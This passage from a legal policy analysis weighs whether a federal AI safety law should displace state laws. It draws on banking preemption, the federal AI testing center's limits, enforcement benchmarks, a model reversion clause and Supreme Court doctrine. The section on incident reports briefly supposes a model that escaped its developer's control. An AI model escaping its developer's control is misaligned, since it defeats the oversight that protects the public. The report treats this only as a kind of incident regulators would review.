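| State lawsuits against national banks | Barred | Allowed, as in *Cuomo* |

Dodd-Frank also made its new consumer finance law a floor that states can exceed, and state attorneys general can enforce it. They must notify the bureau when they sue, and it may join the case but cannot halt it, whereas the US Attorney General could halt a state's suit under the FRONTIER Act. If a majority of states pass resolutions asking for a new consumer rule, the bureau must propose one, but it does not have to adopt it.

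The evidence requirement and the five-year review resemble parts of a reversion clause, but neither has an automatic consequence. The statute does not provide that a preemption finding lapses if the OCC skips the review. In the review, the OCC considers whether the finding should stand, not how well it has enforced federal law.

The OCC also narrowed preemption less than Congress seemed to want. In 2011 it deleted the phrase "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept most of the 2004 list of displaced state laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law* describes the agency as having reaffirmed its broad view of preemption after Dodd-Frank.

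The Supreme Court interpreted the new test in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on escrow accounts, in which homeowners set aside money for taxes and insurance. Bank of America paid nothing, and Alex Cantero, a borrower, sued. An appeals court held that federal law displaced the New York requirement because it tried to control how a national bank used its powers. The justices unanimously threw out that ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a court must judge how much a state law actually interferes with a bank by comparing it with the laws in the Court's earlier cases. Dodd-Frank had ruled out any test that would displace nearly every state law or almost none.

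The Court then sent the case back without deciding whether federal law preempts the escrow law. The Court's test is fairer to the states than the OCC's old one but much harder to apply, and a state legislature may wait years to learn whether its law applies to the biggest banks. In December 2025 the OCC proposed a finding that federal law preempts New York's escrow requirement and similar laws in other states.

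### The bureau retreats

From 2011 to early 2025 the CFPB won about $21 billion in refunds, canceled debts and other relief for consumers. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered the staff to stop nearly all work. Two months later the administration tried to cut the bureau from about 1,700 employees to about 200. A federal judge blocked the layoffs, and the litigation continued into 2026. In July 2025 Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

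The bureau also dropped more than 20 pending cases and planned to halve its examinations, leaving more of the work to the states. The consumer finance statutes remained in force, but the agency Congress had created to enforce them was largely not doing so.

In January 2025 the bureau accused Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest by steering them away from a better account. It dropped the case in late February, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed her own 11 weeks later. When customers reached a $425 million settlement with the bank in a separate suit, she and other attorneys general objected that it was too small, and a judge rejected it in November 2025.

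The bureau had also sued over fraud on Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, but it dropped the case in March 2025. In August, James sued the company that runs the network, alleging that users had lost more than $1 billion. Her suit did not name the three banks the bureau had sued. In December 2025, New York broadened its main consumer protection statute, which had covered only deceptive practices, to let the attorney general also pursue unfair and abusive ones.

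### Whether shared enforcement is enough

New York could act without an official certifying that the CFPB was failing or anyone arguing over a benchmark. It did so in 11 weeks, whereas OSHA's second move against Arizona came after a decade of warnings. When a federal rule is clear but unenforced, standing state authority to sue looks better than any trigger.

State attorneys general can enforce a federal rule only while it exists. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule to limit most large banks' overdraft fees to $5, but in May 2025 Congress and the President canceled it under the Congressional Review Act. The federal floor would let a state write its own cap, but the banking statutes might still preempt that cap for national banks. Under *Cantero*, this would be uncertain until a court had weighed how much the cap interfered with the banks' powers. Against a national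 bank, attorneys general can enforce the bureau's regulations but not the Dodd-Frank Act's general ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, so they lose a basis for suing whenever the bureau repeals a regulation.

States also learn less than federal examiners do. *Cuomo* lets them sue a national bank but not inspect it, and a lawsuit usually starts after customers have noticed a loss. Savers can see that their interest rate is low, but nobody outside an AI developer can see that it skipped a safety test. A state attorney general who could sue but had no access to federal reports and audits would therefore have little to sue over.

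States also differ in their ability to enforce the law. New York has a large legal staff and a history of suing banks, but most states have neither. A few active state offices can protect people everywhere if a company changes its practices nationwide, as an AI developer probably would. But those offices would also set national enforcement priorities, which is part of what supporters of a single national rule object to.

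The banking record supports letting states enforce federal AI rules from the day those rules apply. Making attorneys general wait for a missed benchmark would delay their lawsuits by months. A trigger is useful instead for letting states write their own rules when the federal ones are missing, repealed or too weak. New York needed only the right to sue in the Capital One case, for example, but it would need the right to make law to limit overdraft fees at the same bank.

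## Benchmarks for federal enforcement of an AI safety law

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the federal work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that does not exist yet. A realistic benchmark for that official must account for what the government can do now. Its main office for testing advanced models is a small center in the Commerce Department.

### The federal AI center

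The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it writes guidelines, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, and evaluates American and foreign models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It cannot issue licenses, fines or orders. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither developers nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings.

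The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank that wants the center expanded, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The President requested $27 million in the 2027 budget. IFP estimates that the center would need $26 million a year to do a limited version of its present job and $84 million to do all of it.

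NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, none of them hiring at the end of September 2026, but gives no headcount. The budget sets a rough upper limit on staff size. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so if the center spent nothing on computing, contractors or support staff, $10 million would pay for 28 such employees and the requested $27 million would pay for 77. The center's staff already have 17 assignments from the administration's AI Action Plan.

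The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days on the job, and the next resigned in July. In November the head of NIST was still filling in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to have three senior officials report to two presidential advisers. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the President could bring it more money.

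The FRONTIER Act does not mention the center, but the new Under Secretary would probably need its staff. If the Act covered ten large developers, five of them very large, the office would receive 40 quarterly summaries of risks from the companies' internal use of their models each year, along with ten audit reports, at least ten IVO assessments and ten company replies to them. That is about 70 documents, plus any incident reports, and 28 people could read them. They would have a harder time writing three sets of rules in the first 180 days while also judging applications for IVO licenses. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, from Representative Trahan's office, describes a power to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but the July bill dropped it.

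### Money, work done and accidents

A benchmark can measure the resources the government puts into enforcement, the work it finishes, or whether fewer things go wrong. Each kind has a different problem with its data.

| Benchmark | Who holds the data | Public? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress and the Commerce Department | Yes | The office may spend it on other work |
| Technical staff | The Commerce Department | Not reliably | People on the payroll may be working elsewhere |
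| Rules issued on time | The Federal Register, the government's daily journal | Yes | A weak rule counts as much as a strong one |
| IVOs licensed | The Under Secretary, with a yearly count by GAO | Yes | One IVO may have no room for more clients |
| Assessments finished | IVOs, developers, the Under Secretary and state attorneys general who opt in | With redactions | A developer may ignore the recommendations |
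| Incident reports reviewed | The Under Secretary | No | A quick glance may count as a review |
| Violations answered | The Justice Department and whoever reported them | Lawsuits are, refusals to sue are not | Few known violations may mean that nobody looked |
| Serious incidents | Developers, then the Under Secretary | Yearly totals without names | More reports may mean better reporting |

Funding is the easiest benchmark to check and probably the least useful. Congress gave the center "up to" $10 million for 2026, in text reproduced by Federal Budget IQ, so the department could have spent less without breaking any condition. The right amount is also unclear. In mid-2026, Representative Obernolte proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop. A staffing benchmark would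 lead to the same dispute that OSHA and the states had for years over how many inspectors are enough. It would also miss a transfer like the one Reuters describes, in which three people could still count as center staff while taking instructions from the White House.

Benchmarks for finished work are better because most of them come with a date or a count, but the FRONTIER Act leaves out some of the dates. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report from a developer but sets no deadline. The yearly report to Congress covers only incidents the Under Secretary has reviewed, so an office that received 40 reports and reviewed three could send Congress an accurate report about only those three.

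The data also has to stay available. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed details of the center's testing agreements with three developers from its website without explanation in May 2026, and that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. The Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials that month to ask about the reported order. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, also wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August. The halt was not total, since Khanna quotes a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that the center made with its British counterpart. But no statute required the center to publish anything, so officials could choose what the public saw. A reversion clause should require publication and treat missing figures as a failure, so that an office cannot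 protect its exclusive power by withholding them.

The law is meant to prevent accidents, but in the short run the number of accidents is a poor measure of how well it is enforced. Suppose serious incidents occur independently, averaging two a year under a neglectful regulator and one a year under a diligent one. The neglectful regulator has a 14 percent chance of a year with no incidents, and the diligent one has a 26 percent chance of a year with two or more. An evaluator would need about nine years of data to have an 80 percent chance of recognizing the diligent regulator and only a 5 percent chance of passing the neglectful one. For catastrophes that might happen once in several decades, collecting enough data would take too long to be useful.

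Developers will report more incidents to a regulator they take seriously, so a clause that ended preemption when reports rose would punish the office for doing its job. The yearly total of reports is still worth publishing as background for Congress, but it should not trigger the end of preemption.

### Counting inspections and weighting them

OSHA's experience shows that counting inspections can affect which ones an agency conducts. Until October 2015, the agency set inspection goals in which every inspection counted the same. A one-day visit to a building site earned as much credit as a refinery inspection that took months, so offices trying to meet their goals had good reason to avoid refineries. David Michaels, who ran the agency at the time, argued that the count discouraged the complicated cases that inspectors ought to take on.

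OSHA then switched to "enforcement units". A routine inspection counted as one unit, an ergonomics inspection as five, and an inspection of dangerous chemical processes as seven. In the first year, inspections fell from about 35,800 to about 31,900, which would have looked like weaker enforcement under the old measure. Michaels may have wanted this result, but it is unclear from the drop alone whether inspectors spent the time on harder cases or did less.

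Whoever sets the weights decides which work gets credit. In 2019, under a different administration, OSHA revised the system to give more credit for inspections of falls and other common causes of death in construction, and less for inspections of ergonomics and heat. Both sets of weights are defensible, but an agency that can change its own weights can raise its score without changing its enforcement work.

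An AI office would have the same incentive with incident reports. Staff might need an afternoon to review a report about a stolen password and several weeks for one about a model that escaped its developer's control. If the benchmark only required the office to review 90 percent of reports within 30 days, the sensible way to meet it would be to clear the easy reports and leave the hard ones in the remaining 10 percent. Congress could write a crude weighting into the statute by requiring the office to review every report of the worst incidents on time, and the office could not adjust that weighting later.

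### A model clause

The clause below is illustrative and not taken from any bill. It assumes that state attorneys general can enforce the federal rules from the first day, an arrangement the banking record supports, so reversion only has to determine when states may apply their own rules.

> *Illustration: Section 9A. Duration of preemption.*
>
> (a) *Start.* Section 9 first displaces state law
>
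> (1) on incident reporting, when the federal reporting channel opens;
>
> (2) on disclosure, one year after enactment or 180 days after the Under Secretary issues the framework rules, whichever is later;
>
> (3) on audits and assessments, when very large frontier developers must first retain an IVO.
>
> (b) *Benchmarks.* After that, section 9 continues to apply to a subject only if, in each calendar year,
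>
> (1) on incident reporting, the Under Secretary reviews in writing, within 30 days of receipt, at least 90 percent of developers' reports and every report of harm or loss of control;
>
> (2) on audits and assessments, every very large frontier developer has a licensed IVO;
>
> (3) on each subject, the Attorney General answers every written notice of a violation from the Under Secretary, an IVO or a state attorney general within 180 days, by suing, settling or publishing reasons for doing neither.
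>
> (c) *Decider.* Preemption starts under subsection (a) without any official finding. The Inspector General of the Commerce Department shall publish the results under subsection (b) by March 1 of the following year. A benchmark with no result published by then counts as missed.
>
> (d) *Consequence.* If officials miss a benchmark and do not clear every overdue item within 90 days after March 1, section 9 stops applying to that subject. Existing state laws on it apply again, and states may adopt new ones. Federal requirements remain as a minimum and do not displace a stricter state law. Officials may use the 90-day period only once in any three years.
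>
> (e) *Reinstatement.* Section 9 applies to the subject again 180 days after the Inspector General reports that officials met every benchmark for it in two consecutive full calendar years, both beginning after the lapse.

Subsection (a) prevents many gaps in oversight without measuring anyone's performance, because preemption starts on each subject only when the federal replacement is ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked for much the same thing in its comment on the July bill. Subsection (b) covers an office that issues every rule but later neglects enforcement, which a start date cannot prevent.

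The 90 percent figure is arbitrary, and it is harsh when there are few reports. If eight incident reports arrived in a year and the office reviewed one late, it would score 87.5 percent and miss the benchmark. The 90-day cure period is meant for that kind of lapse. The violation benchmark has no percentage because it requires so little. An attorney general who does not want to sue only has to say so publicly and give a reason.

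An inspector general is an imperfect judge of the benchmarks because the President can remove one, and President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. GAO is further from the President's control, but as an arm of Congress it faces constitutional limits on what it may decide. Counting a missing determination as a missed benchmark at least means an administration gains nothing by leaving the inspector general's post empty. The inspector general would also need copies of the violation notices, because the Justice Department holds the answers to them. The benchmark results, like California's waivers, would need protection from the Congressional Review Act.

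### Four scenarios

If Congress enacted the law on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary's rules and the incident channel would be due on August 28, 2027, and the first safety frameworks on March 1, 2028. The bill sets no date for the first IVO license. If the first one were issued on March 1, 2028, the largest developers would have to retain an IVO by March 1, 2029.

The table is based on the sponsors' reading of section 9, in which that section displaces the California, New York and Illinois laws. On the other reading of "new", the gaps would affect only states other than these three.

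| Scenario | Who governs without the clause | Who governs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on time | Nobody on incident reports until August 28, 2027, on frameworks until March 1, 2028, or on IVO assessments until March 1, 2029; federal law after each date | The states until the same three dates, then federal law |
| Rules and incident channel 120 days late | Nobody on incident reports until December 26, 2027, or on frameworks until March 1, 2028; federal law afterward | The states on incident reports until December 26, 2027, and on disclosure until June 23, 2028; federal law afterward |
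| Rules on time, no IVO ever licensed | Federal law on frameworks, incidents and annual audits; nobody on whether the frameworks are good enough | The same federal law, with the states still free to require audits and assessments |
| Rules and IVOs in place, no federal answer to known violations | Federal law, which only state attorneys general enforce | The same until May 30, 2029, then state disclosure law as well |

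The gap in the first scenario opens even though no official does anything wrong. On March 1, 2027, two months after the New York and Illinois laws took effect, all three states would lose their rules on frontier developers. Federal law would immediately require developers to publish a report on each new model and tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that threatened someone's life. But a company that discovered in May that a copy of its model weights was missing would have no federal office to report to and no state office that could require a report. With the clause, it would report to the same state offices as in February. The burden on developers would be complying for up to two more years with state laws they already follow.

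In the second scenario, the rules arrive on December 26, 2027, leaving developers 66 days to write frameworks that meet them instead of the 186 they should have had. Neither the Act nor the clause moves the framework deadline, but the clause keeps state disclosure law in force until 180 days after the rules arrive, so developers would have to meet both federal and state requirements from March 1 to June 23, 2028. That overlap gives them a reason to press the Commerce Department to finish on time, though it may not be a strong one, since a second framework would not be very expensive for a developer that already publishes one for California.

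The third scenario could happen without neglect. An applicant for an IVO license must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Few organizations could show both today, and a careful Under Secretary might reject every applicant in good faith. GAO's first report on the IVO market, due by March 1, 2028, would show how many licenses existed. Without the clause, no state could require its own assessments to replace the IVOs'. With it, Illinois would keep its audit law, and any other state could pass one, until the federal system was running, regardless of who was at fault for the delay.

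The clause is least effective in the fourth scenario. Suppose two large developers publish no framework by March 1, 2028, which anyone can see from their websites. The Under Secretary notifies the Attorney General on April 1 and gets no response. By the time the 180 days end on September 28, each developer has accrued a maximum penalty of more than $200 million, and no federal official has tried to collect it. The Inspector General reports the unanswered notices by March 1, 2029, the cure period ends on May 30, and state disclosure laws take effect again about 15 months after the violation.

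A more careful Attorney General would meet the benchmark by publishing two paragraphs about enforcement priorities before September 28. The clause can penalize a failure to give reasons, but it does not test whether the reasons are good. Enforcement by state attorneys general is a better remedy here, since any who had opted in could sue in March 2028. Congress could ensure that they are able to sue by then by letting them opt in by letter, without waiting for the Under Secretary's regulations.

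### Other ways to write the trigger

The start dates in subsection (a) are an automatic trigger, like the deadline in chemicals law. They resolve the first three scenarios without any finding. The fourth scenario needs a different kind of trigger, because the dates only show whether something has happened.

A law could tie preemption to agency certification in two ways. If preemption lasted until the Under Secretary certified that federal enforcement had failed, it would probably last forever, because the official would have to admit his or her own failure. If the post were vacant, as the center's was for much of 2026, there would be nobody to issue the certificate. If preemption instead lapsed each year unless the Under Secretary certified success, vacancy and delay would return power to the states. The second version is much better, but the agency would still be judging its own performance,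 so states would need a way to challenge a false certificate in court.

Under a state-petitioned trigger, a state attorney general would present evidence of a missed benchmark to the decider, who would have to answer by a deadline. This trigger suits the fourth scenario best. Attorneys general who opt in receive the incident reports and the IVO assessments, so they could show that the Justice Department gave the same two paragraphs of reasons each time it declined to sue. The drawback is a patchwork that depends on which offices have the staff and willingness to petition. Congress could limit that by making a successful petition count for every state, though one state's case would then end the national rule for developers everywhere. The clause could accept petitions only on the quality of the Attorney General's reasons and leave everything else automatic. A judge would probably end up deciding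 those petitions, which could easily take longer than the 15 months in the scenario.

Full reversion would be simpler to write than reversion by subject, but it would be disproportionate in the third scenario, where the absence of IVOs would bring back state laws on frameworks and incidents even though the federal office was handling those subjects well. Officials would also hesitate to end the whole national rule, as OSHA has hesitated to withdraw whole state plans. Reversion by subject creates boundary disputes. For example, a state law requiring developers to publish audit results concerns both disclosure and audits. Congress could provide that section 9 displaces such a law only while section 9 applies to both subjects.

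The length of a cure period depends on what officials have to fix. Ninety days is enough to read overdue reports or answer old notices, but not to write a rule, which normally requires publishing a draft and considering public comments. The clause avoids this problem by not starting preemption until the rule exists. A cure period also helps developers by warning them that state law may soon return. Without the limit of one use in three years, an office could ignore incident reports until March each year and then clear the backlog during the cure period.

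In the fourth scenario, preemption of disclosure laws could not resume before August 28, 2032, even if officials met every benchmark in 2030 and 2031. States would have regained their power for a little over three years. Supporters of a single national rule will consider that a long time for a lapse the Attorney General could fix in an afternoon. But a much quicker return to preemption would discourage states from using their power, and the threat of reversion would then have little effect. Congress could shorten the period without discouraging states if it let them keep the laws they passed during the lapse, but each lapse would then leave some state laws permanently in force alongside the national rule.

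## Reversion in court

Developers that wanted to keep the national rule could challenge the model clause in court, and a state might have to sue if federal officials denied missing a benchmark. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a clause that ends preemption because a federal agency performed badly. But it has ruled on most of the clause's elements in other laws, and some of the most useful cases involve tariffs and beer.

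### Preemption that depends on a later fact

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else. A developer would argue that the clause does this by letting an inspector general turn off a federal law.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Field v. Clark* (1892). The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, coffee, tea and hides be imported duty-free, but required the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he considered unfair. Importers argued that this let him make law. The Court replied that Congress had already fixed the duties, and that the President only determined whether the condition for charging them had arisen. But the same opinion called the nondelegation doctrine "universally recognized as vital" to the constitutional system, in a passage Whittingham uses as an epigraph in *Vindicating the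 Nondelegation Doctrine*.

*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) went further, upholding a law that let the President raise or lower a duty by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad. He had used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court reasoned that Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is still the test.

The most recent major case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect from telephone companies whatever was "sufficient" to pay for service to rural and poor customers, without setting a rate or a cap. The Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the policy an agency is to pursue and the limits of its authority, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency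 has followed the law. Congress must give agencies more guidance when their decisions affect the whole economy than when they settle a narrow technical point. The Court has found that only two statutes failed this test, both in 1935.

The model clause leaves the decision-maker much less discretion than any of these laws do. Anyone with the records could work out whether the office reviewed 90 percent of incident reports within 30 days. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group that wanted the Court to abandon the intelligible-principle test, still accepted in its brief that Congress can make a law's application depend on executive fact-finding. A vaguer trigger, such as "adequate enforcement", would be riskier but would probably survive too, since "sufficient" did. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that lower courts may develop the idea that broader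 powers need clearer limits.

The clause should also leave the decider no choice about the consequence. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual spending items after signing them. It distinguished the tariff law in *Field v. Clark* partly because that law required the President to act once he had found unfair duties. A clause under which section 9 "stops applying" after a missed benchmark resembles the tariff law. A clause that let the Commerce Secretary end preemption whenever the Secretary thought it wise would look more like the cancellation power, although courts have accepted some broad waiver powers.

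### Who may make the finding

If members of Congress want to decide for themselves whether federal enforcement is good enough, they have to pass a law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Attorney General had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, remain in the country, and the House of Representatives had vetoed that decision. The Supreme Court struck down the veto because any action by Congress that changes people's legal rights has to pass both chambers and go to the President. Under this rule, neither a Senate vote nor a vote of both chambers that bypassed the President could end preemption. Congress could commit to a quick vote on a joint resolution, but the President could veto the resolution.

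GAO has the right skills and more independence than an inspector general. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law under which the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, calculated spending cuts that the President then had to order. Because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, the Court held that he could not carry out laws. Counting late incident reports takes less judgment than forecasting a deficit, but the Court treated interpreting a statute and applying it to facts as executive work, so a binding GAO finding would be legally risky. GAO could safely publish the count and leave the binding finding to someone else.

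The Under Secretary's appointment raises a different problem. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' bill text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could not make final decisions for the executive branch unless a Senate-confirmed superior could review those decisions. The Secretary would therefore need the power to overrule the Under Secretary's certification that federal enforcement had met its benchmarks, which means the agency would be judging itself at both levels.

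An IVO could not decide whether the national rule ends, because it is a private body. The telephone fund survived in court partly because the private company that helps run it gives the commission only non-binding advice. IVOs could likewise supply evidence about late assessments.

This leaves the inspector general, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The Constitution favors officials the President controls, so the lawful choice is also the one most exposed to pressure. The telephone case offers some support for the model clause's rule that a missing result counts as a missed benchmark. Under the commission's rules, a new rate counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days after announcing it, and the Court let that arrangement stand.

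### An order to the states, or a right for developers

Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018) to a 1992 law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey had repealed its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks, and sports leagues sued. The leagues and the federal government defended the 1992 law as ordinary preemption.

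Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a valid preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private parties, not states. The betting provision failed the second requirement because it neither gave anyone a right to take bets nor forbade anyone to do so, which meant it could only be an order to the states.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act passes the anticommandeering test, although it is also worded like an order to states, providing that "no State or political subdivision of a State may adopt or enforce" certain laws. Alito warned against being misled by such phrasing. He read the Airline Deregulation Act, which has nearly the same words, as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. Section 9(b) similarly gives developers a right to be free of state duties in three subjects, and the rest of the bill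 regulates developers directly.

The harder cases involve developers with no federal duties. Section 9(d) defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A startup with a small model would therefore be protected from state laws without being regulated federally. Hung thought that the 2025 moratorium, which had no federal rules behind it, strained the limits of the Tenth Amendment. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* took a stronger view.

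Riggs disagrees in *Moratoria After Murphy*, despite calling broad preemption without a federal standard a bad idea. Riggs argues that Congress can give people a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law without also regulating those people. The airline example supports this argument, because Congress was loosening federal control of fares when it stopped the states from regulating them. A challenge to section 9 on behalf of the startup would therefore probably fail.

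Riggs's argument would also help if "new" in section 9(b) meant "adopted after this Act". California developers would then still have duties that no other state could impose, and a critic could say that the Act gives developers no uniform federal right. Riggs would answer that every developer has the same right not to be subject to later state laws. That answer is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not considered it in a case about a moratorium.

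The word "adopt" in section 9(b) causes more trouble for reversion. Suppose Illinois passed a law in 2028 that would take effect only if preemption lapsed. Read literally, section 9(b) would forbid the legislature to pass that law, which *Murphy* holds Congress cannot do. A court could avoid the conflict by reading section 9(b) as protecting developers only from the law's effects, but Congress should not rely on courts to do so. Riggs suggests writing preemption as a private immunity from liability under state law, which would leave legislatures free to pass such laws in advance.

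Courts would also have to interpret the savings provision for "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticizes the same phrase in the White House framework and finds no history of it in preemption statutes. Its example is a state that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The underlying ban on discrimination is general, but the audit requirement mentions only automated tools, and the framework does not settle which of the two determines whether the law is generally applicable. A state that amended its general data-breach law to mention stolen model weights would face the same dispute.

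### Who can sue over federal neglect

A state that thinks preemption has lapsed can enforce its own law against a developer without suing the federal government. The developer will raise preemption as a defense, and the judge will have to decide whether federal officials missed the benchmark. A developer can also sue first, asking a federal court to bar the state attorney general from enforcing the law. Standing is rarely a problem in either kind of case.

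Suing federal officials for failing to enforce the law is much harder. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines that told immigration officers whom to arrest first. The states said they had to spend more on prisons and social services because fewer people were arrested. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, because a plaintiff ordinarily has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the Court that the result might differ if an administration abandoned its enforcement duties entirely, or if Congress expressly authorized such suits.

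Without a reversion clause, a state that sued because the Justice Department wasn't enforcing the law against AI developers would be in much the same position as Texas. With one, the state's own law is in force if the benchmark is missed, and a state has a strong interest in enforcing its own laws. Courts would then be deciding an ordinary preemption dispute instead of a complaint they usually refuse to hear.

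Plaintiffs with standing face another obstacle. Prisoners awaiting lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for executions. The agency declined, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency standards for using its enforcement power.

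Under the violation benchmark, a judge can check whether the Attorney General answered a notice on time. But a state that challenged the quality of the Attorney General's reasons would be asking for the kind of review that *Chaney* discourages. If Congress wants judges to assess those reasons, it should list acceptable reasons for not enforcing, such as weak evidence or a violation the developer has already corrected.

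The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on suits against federal agencies, lets courts order an agency to act when it has done nothing. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmentalists wanted the government to protect wild land from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires, not general compliance with a broad duty. Under that rule, a court could enforce a duty to issue framework rules within 180 days, and perhaps a duty to review a particular incident report, but not a duty to "supervise developers effectively."

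A court may decline to order an agency to act even when the agency has a specific duty. Courts weigh delay using factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as the TRAC factors. They consider how long the delay has been, whether Congress set a timetable, whether human health is at stake, and what other work an order would delay. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit refused to order the Food and Drug Administration to rule on a generic drug application, though the agency had missed its statutory deadline, because an order would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue. An applicant for an IVO license could lose for the same reason. Even when a court does intervene, it can usually only order the agency to act, as in the deadline suits over chemicals. An automatic trigger restores state power without a court order.

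An inspector general's finding would be easier to challenge than inaction. Because the finding would directly determine whose law applies, a court would probably treat it as final agency action, which the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires for review. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, as Stevens & Lee's *The Administrative State* (2025) explains. A judge would therefore decide independently whether a two-minute look at an incident report counts as a "review", but would still defer to the inspector general's factual findings, such as how many reports arrived late. Federal officials could no longer preserve preemption by reading the benchmark generously, unless Congress had expressly let them define the term.

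Congress should also set a short deadline for these suits. The default deadline is six years, and the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the period starts only when the agency's action injures the plaintiff. Without a shorter deadline, a developer founded in 2034 could challenge a finding from 2029.

### Whether displaced state laws revive

In 1890 the Supreme Court held that states could not ban the sale of liquor from another state while it was still in its original package. Congress responded with the Wilson Act, which made imported liquor subject to state law on arrival. The act took effect on August 8. The next day, in Topeka, Charles Rahrer sold a keg of beer and a pint of whisky that had come from Missouri. Kansas already had a prohibition law, and the sheriff arrested him under it.

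The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Kansas freed Rahrer. It objected that the state's argument would make "a legitimate business one day a crime the next" without any new vote by the Kansas legislature.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *In re Rahrer* (1891). Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that the earlier ruling had limited what such laws could reach but had not annulled them. Kansas had passed a law within its own powers, and Congress had "simply removed an impediment" to enforcing it, so the legislature did not have to pass it again.

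*Rahrer* is the best authority for the view that displaced state laws are dormant rather than repealed. It is an imperfect fit because Congress's silence, which the justices of the time read as a ban on state regulation, blocked the state law in that case, rather than an express preemption clause. Three justices also agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. Still, the logic applies to express preemption, and the truck-brake case, *Myrick*, supports the same view. If preemption of incident reporting lapsed, California should be able to enforce SB 53 at once.

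A state law passed during preemption is less secure. Fuller contrasted the Kansas law with one that a state had no power to pass. If section 9 still barred states from adopting laws, a developer would argue that Illinois had no power to pass its 2028 law.

A state law also cannot revive if the state has repealed it. After the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, Arizona's highest court held that the state could again enforce an abortion ban from 1864. Wisconsin's highest court held in 2025 that later statutes had impliedly repealed a ban from 1849. Constitutional rulings rather than preemption had blocked those laws, but state judges would also have to decide whether the state had repealed an AI law. If California rewrote SB 53 during preemption to remove its incident deadlines, the deadlines would not return when preemption ended.

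The model clause provides that existing state laws "apply again" after a lapse. This wording should change, because Congress can end its preemption of a state's law but cannot order the state to apply it.

### Penalties for earlier conduct

Fuller found nothing retroactive in Rahrer's case, since the sale came after the Wilson Act took effect. A state that fined a developer in 2030 for skipping a report in 2028, when section 9 applied, would have a much weaker case, because the developer had a federal right not to file the report. The Constitution forbids states to punish conduct that was not criminal when it took place. That ban covers only criminal laws, but judges also presume that Congress does not intend new civil penalties for past conduct.

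Continuing events are more difficult. Suppose preemption of incident reporting lapsed on May 30, 2029, and a developer had discovered the theft of its model weights on May 28. California's 15-day period would end on June 12. The state could argue that the violation was the failure to report by June 12, just as Rahrer's crime was the sale on August 9, although his liquor had reached Kansas in July. That argument is good here, but it would be poor if the developer had discovered the theft two years before the lapse. Congress should specify the date that determines whether state law applies.

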